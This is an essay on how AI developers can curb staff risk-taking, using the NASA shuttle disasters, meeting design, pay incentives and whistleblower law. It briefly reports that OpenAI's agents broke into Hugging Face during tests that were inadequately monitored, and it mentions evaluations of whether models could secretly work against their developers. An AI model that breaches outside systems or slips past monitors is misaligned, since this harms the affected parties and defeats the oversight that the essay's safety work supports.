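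In January 2003, a piece of foam struck the wing of NASA's space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers asked for images of the damage, but managers turned them down, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. The investigating board recommended an independent technical authority that would own the safety requirements and decide on every request to waive them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. Under a similar rule, Chloe would have needed a waiver from someone who had nothing to gain from launching on Friday.

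NASA set up such an authority, but its objections were not always final. In June 2006, the chief engineer and the head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery before further work on its foam. Michael Griffin, who led NASA, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely, which doesn't prove that he was right. But because they objected, Griffin had to accept the risk openly and give his reasons, whereas the doubts about Columbia had stopped at middle management.

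### What AI developers have agreed to

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, with "employee-like access". At the end of the month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI.

The accord encourages each company to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. It also covers internal controls and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An evaluator could take a finding to that committee if the managers running a launch would rather ignore it. But directors also have a stake in the company's success, and the whole accord is voluntary, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan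 to stop AI from going rogue*.

Anthropic has given outside evaluators more access than OpenAI has. In October it gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto what METR publishes, and METR can publicly dispute the redactions. Staff may share unrestricted information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on similar risks, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios modelos* (2026) reports.

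OpenAI followed on 16 November, announcing four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms in detail, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes further limits. The table compares OpenAI's terms with those for METR and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio at Anthropic.

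| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Main terms and limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Access close to an employee's; publishes without approval |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they meet |
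| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, with a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

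Critics accept that this is useful work but deny that it fulfils Altman's promise. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages on Slack. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo Research's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. (Mother Jones, one of the sharper critics, disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

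As thezvi points out, none of OpenAI's four evaluators is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety practices. This is the most important gap for anyone concerned with staff conduct, because an evaluator may learn a great deal about a model without finding out that a team skipped a check to meet a deadline.

METR's role at Anthropic covers company practices. In November, METR published a report that gave the public new information about how much AI was speeding up the company's model development. According to NPR, the report led to calls for regulation.

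None of the terms described in these accounts lets an evaluator vote in a launch review or stop a test. In that respect, embedded evaluators are more like auditors than NASA's technical authority. They can put pressure on a company by publishing, but often long after the decision. Apollo Research itself warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedding may achieve little if the findings don't affect decisions about development.

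### Testing models and influencing staff

When an independent evaluator finds a dangerous behaviour that a developer has missed, the finding is useful even if it doesn't change how staff behave. An evaluator's presence might also make engineers more careful, because they expect questions about how they set up a test. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens at AI developers, so it would be a mistake to count the faults that evaluators find in models as evidence that staff are taking fewer risks.

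The driving-game experiment with an older observer gives some reason to think an observer's presence affects risk-taking, but that observer was in the room while the player chose, and most of OpenAI's engineers may never meet an evaluator under the current terms. The effect is more plausible at Anthropic because METR's team has office space there and staff can talk to it freely.

Even so, six people can attend only a small share of a large company's decisions. Suppose staff take an unnecessary risk in 10% of tests, and having an evaluator in the planning meeting halves that rate. If evaluators attend 5% of the meetings, the overall rate falls only from 10% to 9.75%. Unannounced visits might do more, since every team would know it could get one. The Californian study doesn't show how much more. Levine acknowledged that it did not measure how the threat of inspection affects workplaces that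 inspectors don't visit.

Bringing in evaluators could even make staff less willing to speak up. Two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, CNBC reported. He has an obvious grievance, but colleagues who believe his explanation for the dismissals have a reason to avoid the evaluators.

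### Capture

Even without bribery, evaluators can come to see things as their hosts do, a problem known as capture. If Farid has lunch with Chloe's team every day for a year, he will probably come to like them, and he may hope to work there one day. The NRC moves its resident inspectors between plants partly for this reason. OpenAI's protocol for evaluators includes "cool off periods" and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

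Business ties between evaluators and developers are a more obvious danger. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly, although the two companies already run a joint business group. Several evaluators have argued in an open letter that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the developer. The choice of Accenture also appears to conflict with Anthropic's own conditions for evaluators, which Infobae reports include economic and operational independence. Anthropic accepts that standards for funding are unsettled, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

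Goodfire's position is less clear. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Refusing that much money is a sign of independence, but thezvi also thinks Goodfire's new role looks a lot like contract work.

### Dependence on the host

An unpaid evaluator can still depend on the company for access. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of an evaluation team. Outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face incident had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or missing key details.

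Evaluators who can talk to a developer's staff may not be able to publish what they learn. Apollo Research can publish something based on conversations with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned an open connection and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo Research would need to find the connection in a log. Otherwise it could report only that OpenAI had declined and how that limited its conclusions.

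In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access. This openness helps even when a company refuses the other two, because readers can discount a reassuring report that rests on little evidence. Legally required minimum terms would be stronger, since evaluators would not have to negotiate for them.

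Companies also want a say in when findings are published. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This is sensible if a report would reveal a flaw that attackers could use. Without a fixed deadline, though, a company could also use it to hold back an embarrassing finding until after a launch.

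### Loss of responsibility among insiders

Engineers may check their own work less carefully if they know someone else will check it. Suppose they catch 60% of badly isolated tests by themselves, and 40% go ahead. An evaluator who catches 60% of what they miss brings this down to 16% (0.4 × 0.4). If the engineers relax and catch only 20%, the figure rises to 32% (0.8 × 0.4). If they stop checking altogether, it returns to 40%, and the company is paying for an evaluator without any overall improvement.

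Apollo Research's principles offer a partial safeguard. Under these principles, developers should make specific claims about safety, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. For a single test, Chloe would have to state in writing that the environment had no internet connection before Farid looked at it. She could no longer leave the question to him, and she would have to lie to go ahead.

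It would also help if Farid checked a random sample of tests instead of all of them, because the engineers could not then rely on him to catch their mistakes. The company can check whether they are relying on him by recording who found each fault. If the engineers catch a smaller share of the faults after Farid arrives, and the tests have not become harder to check, they have probably started leaving the checking to him.

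## Making it possible to object in a meeting

Choosing the right people for a review achieves little if they can't object or if their objections make no difference. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers objected to launching the space shuttle Challenger the next morning, and their own managers overruled them that night.

### The Challenger teleconference

The engineers worked in Utah for Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets. They and their managers spoke by telephone with NASA staff in Alabama and Florida. Forecasters expected a freezing night, and the engineers were worried about the O-rings, rubber seals that stop hot gas from escaping through the joints of the boosters. Rubber stiffens in the cold and seals more slowly. The engineers advised NASA to delay the launch until the weather was at least as warm as it had been for the coldest previous launch.

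NASA's managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol asked for a few minutes to talk privately. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued their case again and stopped when they saw that they were not persuading anyone. A senior executive then told the head of engineering to think like a manager instead of an engineer. Four managers decided without asking the other engineers for their views. When the call resumed, Thiokol recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. Challenger broke up just over a minute after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

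The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Challenger accident, concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position at NASA's urging, against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. It also found that the officials who made the final launch decision never heard about the argument.

The engineers spoke up clearly and early, but in the discussion they had to prove that the launch was unsafe, when NASA would normally have expected its contractor to show that it was safe. NASA also invited disagreement only after Thiokol had given its official answer, when anyone who objected would have been contradicting their own bosses in front of the company's biggest customer.

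### Groupthink or a slow drift

One explanation is groupthink, a term the psychologist Irving Janis made popular in the 1970s. He argued that members of a close-knit group can value agreement so much that they suppress their doubts, pressure anyone who dissents, and mistake silence for consent. Later writers applied the idea to the teleconference. It fits the private discussion and the silence at the end, but not the rest of the evening as well, because the participants worked for different organisations in three states and argued openly for hours.

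The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a rival account in 1996. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged some O-rings. Each time, engineers and managers studied the damage, judged it tolerable and continued the flights, and each safe return made the next case look more ordinary. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. By January 1986, Thiokol's engineers were using charts they had put together in a few hours to argue against conclusions that they and their colleagues had been signing for years.

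Those charts had a gap. They concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings, among which there was no obvious link with temperature. The commission later looked at all the flights, and the link was plain. Every one of the coldest launches had damage, and most of the warmer ones had none. (Someone who studies only badly isolated tests at an AI developer could miss the effect of deadlines in the same way.)

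The two accounts call for different remedies. If Janis is right, a better-run meeting might have saved the crew, for example one in which the managers had to ask each engineer for a recommendation. If Vaughan is right, even a perfectly open meeting might have ended in a launch, because most people there had come to see O-ring damage as normal. The remedy then has to start years earlier, with a written limit on acceptable damage and a decision by someone new whenever a flight exceeds it.

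Suppose an AI developer decides in January that it will launch no model with more than three unexplained alerts from its monitoring system. The next four launches go ahead with 2, 5, 9 and 14 alerts. The fourth has nearly five times the January limit, but the reviewers compare each launch only with the previous one and see a modest rise. They may believe that 14 alerts are normal. If so, they are no longer knowingly taking a risk, and encouraging them to speak up won't help because they have no doubts to voice.

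*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, draws a lesson from Challenger that applies under either account. It says that permission to raise a concern isn't enough to prevent the outcome, and that the organisation needs to agree beforehand to treat that concern as decisive, so that nobody has to win the argument again each time.

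Something similar may have happened at OpenAI before its agents broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which 20 members of Congress wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account is third-hand, since the lawmakers were citing The New York Times. If it is accurate, at least some of OpenAI's problem was that executives chose speed after employees had warned them of the danger, rather than that employees stayed silent.

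OpenAI has since said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. A replay makes a monitor look better than it is, because its designers already know what to look for, but the result still suggests that the two employees were asking for something useful.

### Written judgements and speaking order

The easiest change to a meeting is to have everyone write down a recommendation before anyone speaks. Suppose three of seven reviewers have doubts about a launch, but each will speak up only if someone else does first. All three stay silent, and the chair thinks everyone agrees. With written recommendations, the chair would see that three of the seven want to wait.

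The best-known evidence comes from Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s. Asch asked people to say which of several lines matched another in length, after a row of his accomplices had all given the same wrong answer. Many participants sometimes went along with the accomplices, although people almost never got the answer wrong when alone. Participants conformed much less when they could write their answers privately.

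Asch's line-judging task had an obvious right answer and no consequences for a mistake, which makes it very different from a launch review. Reviewers who are unsure may rely on their colleagues more than Asch's participants did, or less if they trust their own expertise. Discussion also tends to push a group further in the direction it already leans, which is another reason to record opinions beforehand. This procedure usually fails because the chair announces a view before collecting the opinions, or reads out only the majority's.

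Asking junior staff to speak first is meant to stop them from echoing their seniors. British courts martial have long taken their members' opinions in ascending order of rank, which is evidence that the rule is workable but not that it improves verdicts. The rule can also backfire, because a new graduate who already knows what the head of research wants may simply repeat it, and one who doesn't has to take a position without knowing whether anyone senior agrees. Having everyone write down their views before speaking in order of seniority avoids some of this, because the graduate has already put her view in writing.

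Changing the speaking order in a meeting doesn't help people who aren't there. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) interviewed eight people whose work involved thinking about possible harms from AI systems. One said their team usually left a designer out of hazard discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title". Another described engineers who withheld details from a safety team they considered not technical enough. Eight interviews are too few to establish how common this is, especially since the researchers had approached 37 people and suspected that the topic put some of them off.

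### Real dissenters and assigned ones

In another version of Asch's experiment, participants conformed far less often when one accomplice gave the right answer. They also conformed less when the accomplice gave a wrong answer that differed from the majority's. At least in this setting, even a dissenter who was wrong made it easier for others to disagree.

A company might therefore appoint a devil's advocate to argue against launching. Kroll and colleagues cite work by Charlan Nemeth and others (2001) as evidence that this has limited effects when the dissent isn't authentic or others in the meeting see it as a procedural exercise. Colleagues can ignore an argument the speaker doesn't believe, and the speaker has no reason to persist after making it.

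Kroll and colleagues want AI developers to involve critics, including what they call "curmudgeons", people who dwell on the worst case. They think such people counter the optimism common in technology companies. They suggest giving critics a definite task, such as challenging an assurance case, in which a developer makes specific claims about a system's safety and supports each with evidence. A critic can then ask what evidence supports the claim that a test environment is closed, a question that is harder to dismiss than general pessimism.

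Kroll and colleagues also say that, to have an effect, a critic needs independence, access to the relevant information, protection from retaliation, and influence over decisions. Thiokol's engineers had the information but too little influence. Kroll and colleagues argue from past disasters and did not test whether critics reduce risk-taking at an AI developer.

A company can look for sincere disagreement, although it can't create it. If the written recommendations show that two people want to wait, the chair can ask them to make the case for waiting instead of appointing a devil's advocate. If all the recommendations favour launching, the chair could ask who in the company is most worried about this model and invite that person. The chair would need to assign a critic only if nobody sincerely objects.

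### Imagining that the launch has failed

In a premortem, the team assumes that the project has already failed, and everyone offers reasons why. The psychologist Gary Klein described the method in 2007. Kroll and colleagues explain that it makes voicing reservations legitimate when people would otherwise keep them to themselves. Someone who predicts a disaster in an ordinary meeting may look disloyal, which is less likely when everyone has to predict one.

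That is a plausible mechanism, but it isn't a measured reduction in risk-taking. A team can easily list 20 ways the launch could go wrong and still launch on the original date. For the exercise to affect the decision, the team needs to assign each serious scenario to a named person, who will check it by a set date before the launch.

Martelaro and colleagues' interviews suggest how such exercises fail. One participant had developed a method for analysing hazards, but a company that liked the thinking behind it found it too complicated for its timetable. A consultant complained that some organisations analyse hazards mainly to placate newer staff. The researchers also heard that organisations had avoided looking for hazards in case knowing about them made the organisation culpable.

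One company instead paid a bonus to employees who had reported a potential failure that later occurred. But the scheme pays nothing for a warning that leads someone to fix the problem, because the failure then never happens.

### Checklists

A checklist can make an awkward question routine. Under the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, team members introduce themselves by name and role before the first cut and are then asked about any concerns with the operation. A nurse who has already spoken may find it easier to speak again, and answering a checklist question is less confrontational than interrupting a surgeon.

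Haynes and colleagues (2009) compared deaths and complications at eight hospitals around the world before and after the hospitals introduced this checklist, and found that both fell substantially. Urbach and colleagues (2014) made a similar comparison across hospitals in Ontario, Canada, where the province had begun requiring hospitals to report their use of checklists, and found no significant reduction in either.

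Both studies compared the same hospitals at different times, so other changes could have added to the checklist's effect or hidden it. The hospitals in the earlier study had chosen to take part and had local teams introducing the checklist, whereas Ontario's were responding to a government requirement. Nearly all the Ontario hospitals reported using the checklist, but a completed form doesn't show that staff stopped to listen to each other. Surgery in Ontario may also have been safe enough already to leave less room for improvement.

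These results conflict, so it is hard to recommend a checklist by itself. The American veterans' hospitals that reported fewer deaths had combined theirs with a day of team training and a year of coaching. Kroll and colleagues warn that safety paperwork can become a ritual, and that a large number of irrelevant documents can be worse than none. For an AI developer, a short list of questions that need answers in words is probably harder to fake than a long list of boxes to tick. For example, "How do you know that the environment is closed?" takes more effort to answer falsely than "Environment closed: yes/no".

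### The right to stop

The procedures described so far make doubts known, but managers can still overrule them, as Thiokol's managers did. Some factories and oil companies let any employee stop work that looks dangerous, and restart only after someone has investigated. Managers then need a reason to resume work, instead of employees having to persuade them to pause it.

The right to halt a test can be worth having even though most stops will turn out to have been unnecessary. Suppose halting a test costs a company $100,000 and a serious incident would cost $10 million. A stop pays for itself if the chance that it prevents an incident is above 1%. If one stop in 50 prevents an incident, the company spends $5 million on the 50 stops and saves $10 million, even though 49 of the 50 employees were wrong. A manager who scolds people for false alarms will therefore deter stops that the company should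 want.

The right to object most often fails because nobody dares to use it. It also doesn't help when the only person who knows about a danger is the one taking the risk. Chloe knew the connection was open when she ran her test on it, and she could have stopped without needing a right to object.

Kroll and colleagues describe a way of objecting that depends less on individual courage. Large technology companies use site reliability engineering to keep their services running. A team agrees in advance how much downtime it will tolerate, known as an error budget, and delays new features if it exceeds that limit. Senior managers can usually override the rule, but doing so is deliberately burdensome and requires a written review afterwards. An engineer who wants a delay can point to a limit that her managers have already accepted.

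Kroll and colleagues point out that the comparison between reliability and safety work is limited. Reliability work can accept some failures, and it is in the company's interest because a service that keeps crashing loses customers. Safety work tries to avoid certain losses altogether, and the company may not suffer most of the harm if they happen.

### What happens to people who object

People deciding whether to object will look at what happened to the last person who did. Amy Edmondson, a professor at Harvard Business School, calls a team psychologically safe if its members believe they can raise concerns and admit mistakes without punishment or humiliation. Kroll and colleagues regard psychological safety as central to safety, but note that research in this area measures productivity and profit more often than safety itself.

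In an early study of hospital units, Edmondson found that better-led teams reported more drug errors, probably because their nurses were more willing to report them. A risk lead who introduces the procedures described above should therefore expect more recorded concerns at first. If the lead treated this rise as a sign of failure, staff would learn to stop reporting.

A friendly team can't protect someone from a decision made several levels above it, so the law also matters. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the dangers that worry AI staff are not illegal. The opinion piece *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage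 the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but few employees can count on that much attention.

The California Legislature has since passed SB 53, which protects whistleblowers at AI companies. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's transparency rules. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows such a danger or breach.

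Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Officers and directors do not receive reports in which they are accused.

The law makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee who has been dismissed, for example, has to show that her reporting was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. This addresses Sayidali and colleagues' concern that staff can almost never prove why an employer got rid of them.

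However, the protection is narrow:

- It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who happens to notice an open connection may not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law might protect her.
- A catastrophic risk means one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Most badly isolated tests fall short of that.
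- Staff can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a covered colleague with power to investigate or fix the problem. Outside safety groups and journalists are not on the list.

An employee is more likely to be protected if the company has broken its own published safety framework, because SB 53 also penalises such breaches. A detailed framework therefore gives staff more commitments to cite, which is also a reason for cautious company lawyers to keep it vague.

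A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover current employees, former employees and contractors. It would protect reports that a company failed to respond to a specific danger to public safety, even if the danger fell below California's threshold. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported that the bill was still pending in early November.

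### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers who had publicly criticised the pace of AI development. Their dismissal is the most prominent recent test of whether AI staff can object safely. The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in the Hindustan Times.

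In September 2026, OpenAI was investigating a leak about the design of its models. Its security team asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. A week later, the company fired all three. Greenblatt denies leaking anything, and the three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

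OpenAI said that the researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reprints a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, and that the decision was unrelated to raising safety concerns.

The researchers' accounts differ from this and from one another:

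- Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that the company told him, without details and only verbally, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reported. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.
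- Balesni had shared a proposal for keeping that reasoning visible with Greenblatt. He said that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it and that he had removed company secrets first.
- Wang said that the company told her it was firing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year before, and had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it. OpenAI's spokeswoman said that the access itself was not the problem.

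According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, most outsiders who commented believed the researchers. They had some reason to be suspicious, because OpenAI gave no written explanation and in 2024 had reportedly fired two other safety researchers for alleged leaking (Transformer, *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*). But OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, and it had tolerated a good deal of criticism. Three weeks before his dismissal, Korbak posted that he was "quite unhappy" with much of what the company did and very happy to be allowed to say so.

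The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI says it has evidence that the researchers' letter leaves out but hasn't published it, and the researchers have an obvious interest in having their version believed. The dismissals could discourage objections either way, because even if OpenAI fired the three for breaking rules, staff who can't tell which rules were broken may decide to say nothing to evaluators.

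A company can reduce this damage without tolerating leaks. It can write down what staff may tell an evaluator and through which channels, as Korbak has asked. It can give written reasons for a dismissal. Before it fires anyone who has raised a safety concern in the past year, it can have an uninvolved board member or outside lawyer review the evidence.

### One launch review, from agenda to record

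Suppose Chloe's company holds its launch review on Friday morning, the day after her test. Ruth, the chair, works in security and has no bonus tied to the launch. On Wednesday she sends out an agenda with one main question: "What shows that this model can't break into outside systems, and how do we know?" Those who want to launch therefore have to show that the model is safe. She attaches the limits the company set in the spring, including a rule that a test counts as evidence only if somebody has confirmed that the environment was closed.

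On Friday, before anyone speaks, each of the six people present writes down whether to launch or wait, their main reason, and what would change their mind. Four write "launch" and two write "wait". Ruth reads all the reasons aloud without names. One person wrote that the test log shows software downloads, which a closed environment should have blocked.

Ruth then asks for comments, starting with the newest member. Priya, who joined in the spring, says she wrote the note about downloads. She might have kept quiet if Marcus, the head of product, had opened the meeting by saying how much depended on today. Next, everyone spends five minutes imagining that, by Christmas, the model has broken into a customer's systems. Two people independently suggest that the test missed the danger because of how Chloe set it up.

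Working through her checklist, Ruth asks how the team knows the environment was closed. Chloe says that it wasn't, and that a closed run would have taken two more days. The company has promised not to discipline anyone for an honest answer at this point, so Chloe has less reason to pretend leaving it open was a mistake.

Marcus objects that the last three launches also relied on open tests and nothing went wrong. That is true, and a group without a written limit might have found it reassuring. Ruth points to the rule from the spring, under which the test doesn't count and the launch should wait until a closed run finishes on Tuesday.

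The rule lets one named executive overrule it in writing. She does so, because a large customer has planned its own announcement for that afternoon. Before the meeting ends, Ruth reads out what she has recorded:

- **Concern:** the only test of hacking ability ran with an open connection, so it doesn't meet the company's limit.
- **Dissent:** Priya and Farid, the outside evaluator, recommend waiting. A clean result from a closed run would change their minds.
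- **Decision:** launch today. The executive accepts the risk, and gives the customer's announcement as her reason.
- **Follow-up:** Chloe starts a closed run this afternoon. If it fails, the company withdraws the model on Tuesday. Ruth sends this record to the board's safety committee today.

The procedures have changed who is taking the risk, though they have not prevented it. On Thursday an engineer took a chance that nobody else knew about. By Friday afternoon, an executive has accepted the risk under her own name, with the objections attached to her decision, and the board can ask her about it before Tuesday.

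Six months later, Ruth can look up how Priya's pay review went and how often executives have overruled the limit. If they have overruled it in most launch reviews, the limit now has little effect, and the company is repeating what NASA did with its O-rings. If nobody has written "wait" in 20 reviews, the launches may all have been easy, but Ruth should ask a few people in private before she concludes that.

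## Reducing pressure from deadlines, pay and rivals

In the invented launch review, the executive heard every objection and still launched on Friday, because a large customer had planned an announcement for that afternoon. Better meetings don't remove that kind of pressure. To do that, a company has to change its launch dates, what it pays people for, or how it reacts to rivals.

### How commercial pressure reaches one engineer

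Managers seldom order anyone to take a risk. Suppose a rival announces that its new model will come out in ten days. Marcus, the head of product at Chloe's company, brings his launch forward by a week. This cuts the test team's time from ten working days to five, so its manager asks everyone what they can do faster. Chloe may never think about the rival, only that the closed setup takes two days she no longer has.

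Pay gives an employee a personal stake in launches. She may get a bonus for shipping on time. A promotion panel can see that she launched a model, but not that she prevented an accident. She also has unvested shares, which she loses if she resigns or the company dismisses her, and which will be worth more if its launches go well. Managers don't have to be reckless to give in to commercial pressure. Thiokol's managers reversed their advice against launching Challenger to suit a major customer, a motive that many businesses would recognise.

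It is hard to tell from outside a company whether a rival influenced a release date. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, days before Anthropic's shares began trading, and said the model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work. OpenAI was also raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The timing may be a coincidence. An evaluator inside the company could find out by asking when managers set the date, whether they moved it after news about a rival, and which tests they shortened to meet it.

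### What the gamble is worth to an employee

Suppose Chloe gains $50,000 if the model ships on Friday. She also has $1 million in unvested shares, which the company would cancel if her open connection led to an incident. She puts the chance of an incident at 2%, and the chance that it would come to light before her shares vest at 50%. Her expected loss is:

0.02 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

Shipping on Friday therefore leaves her $40,000 better off on average.

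Suppose each day of delay costs the company $5 million in sales, and an incident would cost it $1 billion. Waiting two days costs $10 million and avoids an expected loss of $20 million (0.02 × $1 billion). The company should therefore want her to wait, but its pay scheme rewards her for not waiting.

Deferred pay is a common answer to this problem. Longer vesting helps only by making it more likely that an incident will come to light before her shares vest, and in this example it can at most double that chance. If discovery before vesting were certain, her expected loss would rise to $20,000, which is still $30,000 less than the bonus. Even then, the risk of an incident would have to exceed 5% for her to gain financially by waiting.

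Deferral has more effect when harm is slow to appear. If there were only a 5% chance of discovering the incident before the original vesting date, longer vesting would raise her expected loss 20-fold, from $1,000 to $20,000. Deferral might therefore work better for a flaw that attackers exploit years later than for a failed test that everyone hears about within a week.

Paying staff in shares can also backfire. If an on-time launch raises the value of an employee's $1 million in unvested shares by 3%, she gains another $30,000, which more than cancels her expected loss from an incident. The shares also give her a reason to conceal an incident until they vest, and they make objecting expensive. A colleague with $1 million unvested, who thinks he has a 5% chance of losing his job if he complains, expects to lose $50,000 by complaining.

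Changing the bonus is simpler. If the company paid the $50,000 once the model had passed its safety checks, whether on Friday or the following Tuesday, Chloe would gain nothing by skipping one, and an expected loss of $10,000 would be reason enough to wait. The company could also penalise the choice instead of the accident. If it audited one test in four and an undeclared open connection cost her the bonus and $200,000 in shares, her expected loss would be $62,500 (0.25 × $250,000). It would need to exempt people who report their own open connections, because otherwise engineers would mostly learn to hide them.

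Few people do such sums during a working day. Chloe reckoned that it would "probably be fine", which may mean that she treated 2% as zero. If so, no vesting schedule would have affected her, because she would have expected no loss to share in. The bonus, however, was due on Friday and easy to picture. This makes the case for changing the bonus stronger than it looks from the arithmetic alone.

### Injuries at companies that just meet their forecasts

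Financial analysts forecast the profits of publicly traded companies, and investors can react sharply to a small miss. eBay's share price fell 22% after its earnings for the last quarter of 2004 were one cent below the forecast. Managers whose companies are close to the forecast therefore have a strong reason to find a little extra profit.

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, studied production pressure by combining American companies' financial results with injury records from the federal workplace safety regulator. They compared companies that had met or just beaten analysts' earnings forecasts, many of which had probably strained to do so, with those that had missed the forecasts or beaten them comfortably.

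OHS Insider reported, from data for 2002 to 2011, that about one worker in 24 was injured at companies that met or just beat their forecasts, against one in 27 at other companies. That is roughly 46 more injured workers in every 10,000. With other factors controlled for, injury rates were between 5% and 15% higher in the periods when a company met or just beat its forecast.

This is a correlation, and a busy year could explain it by both lifting profits past the forecast and causing more injuries. The comparison might also understate the effect, since some of the companies that missed their forecasts had presumably strained just as hard to meet them.

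Among the companies that just met their forecasts, injuries were higher where output per worker had risen and where managers had cut discretionary spending, which makes pressure a more convincing explanation. Caskey and Ozel think these cuts included money for safety oversight and training. If so, pressure also weakens training, as it did when Anna's team cancelled her induction to meet a launch date.

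Caskey and Ozel's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) reports that the link between earnings forecasts and injuries was weaker in industries with strong unions, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with large government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Caskey and Ozel concluded that managers and employees may need to be more aware of safety while they pursue financial goals, which seems to support training. Unions, compensation costs and contract rules raise awareness too, but they also change what a company loses when it takes a chance. A government that buys AI models could similarly refuse to buy from developers with a poor record of containing them.

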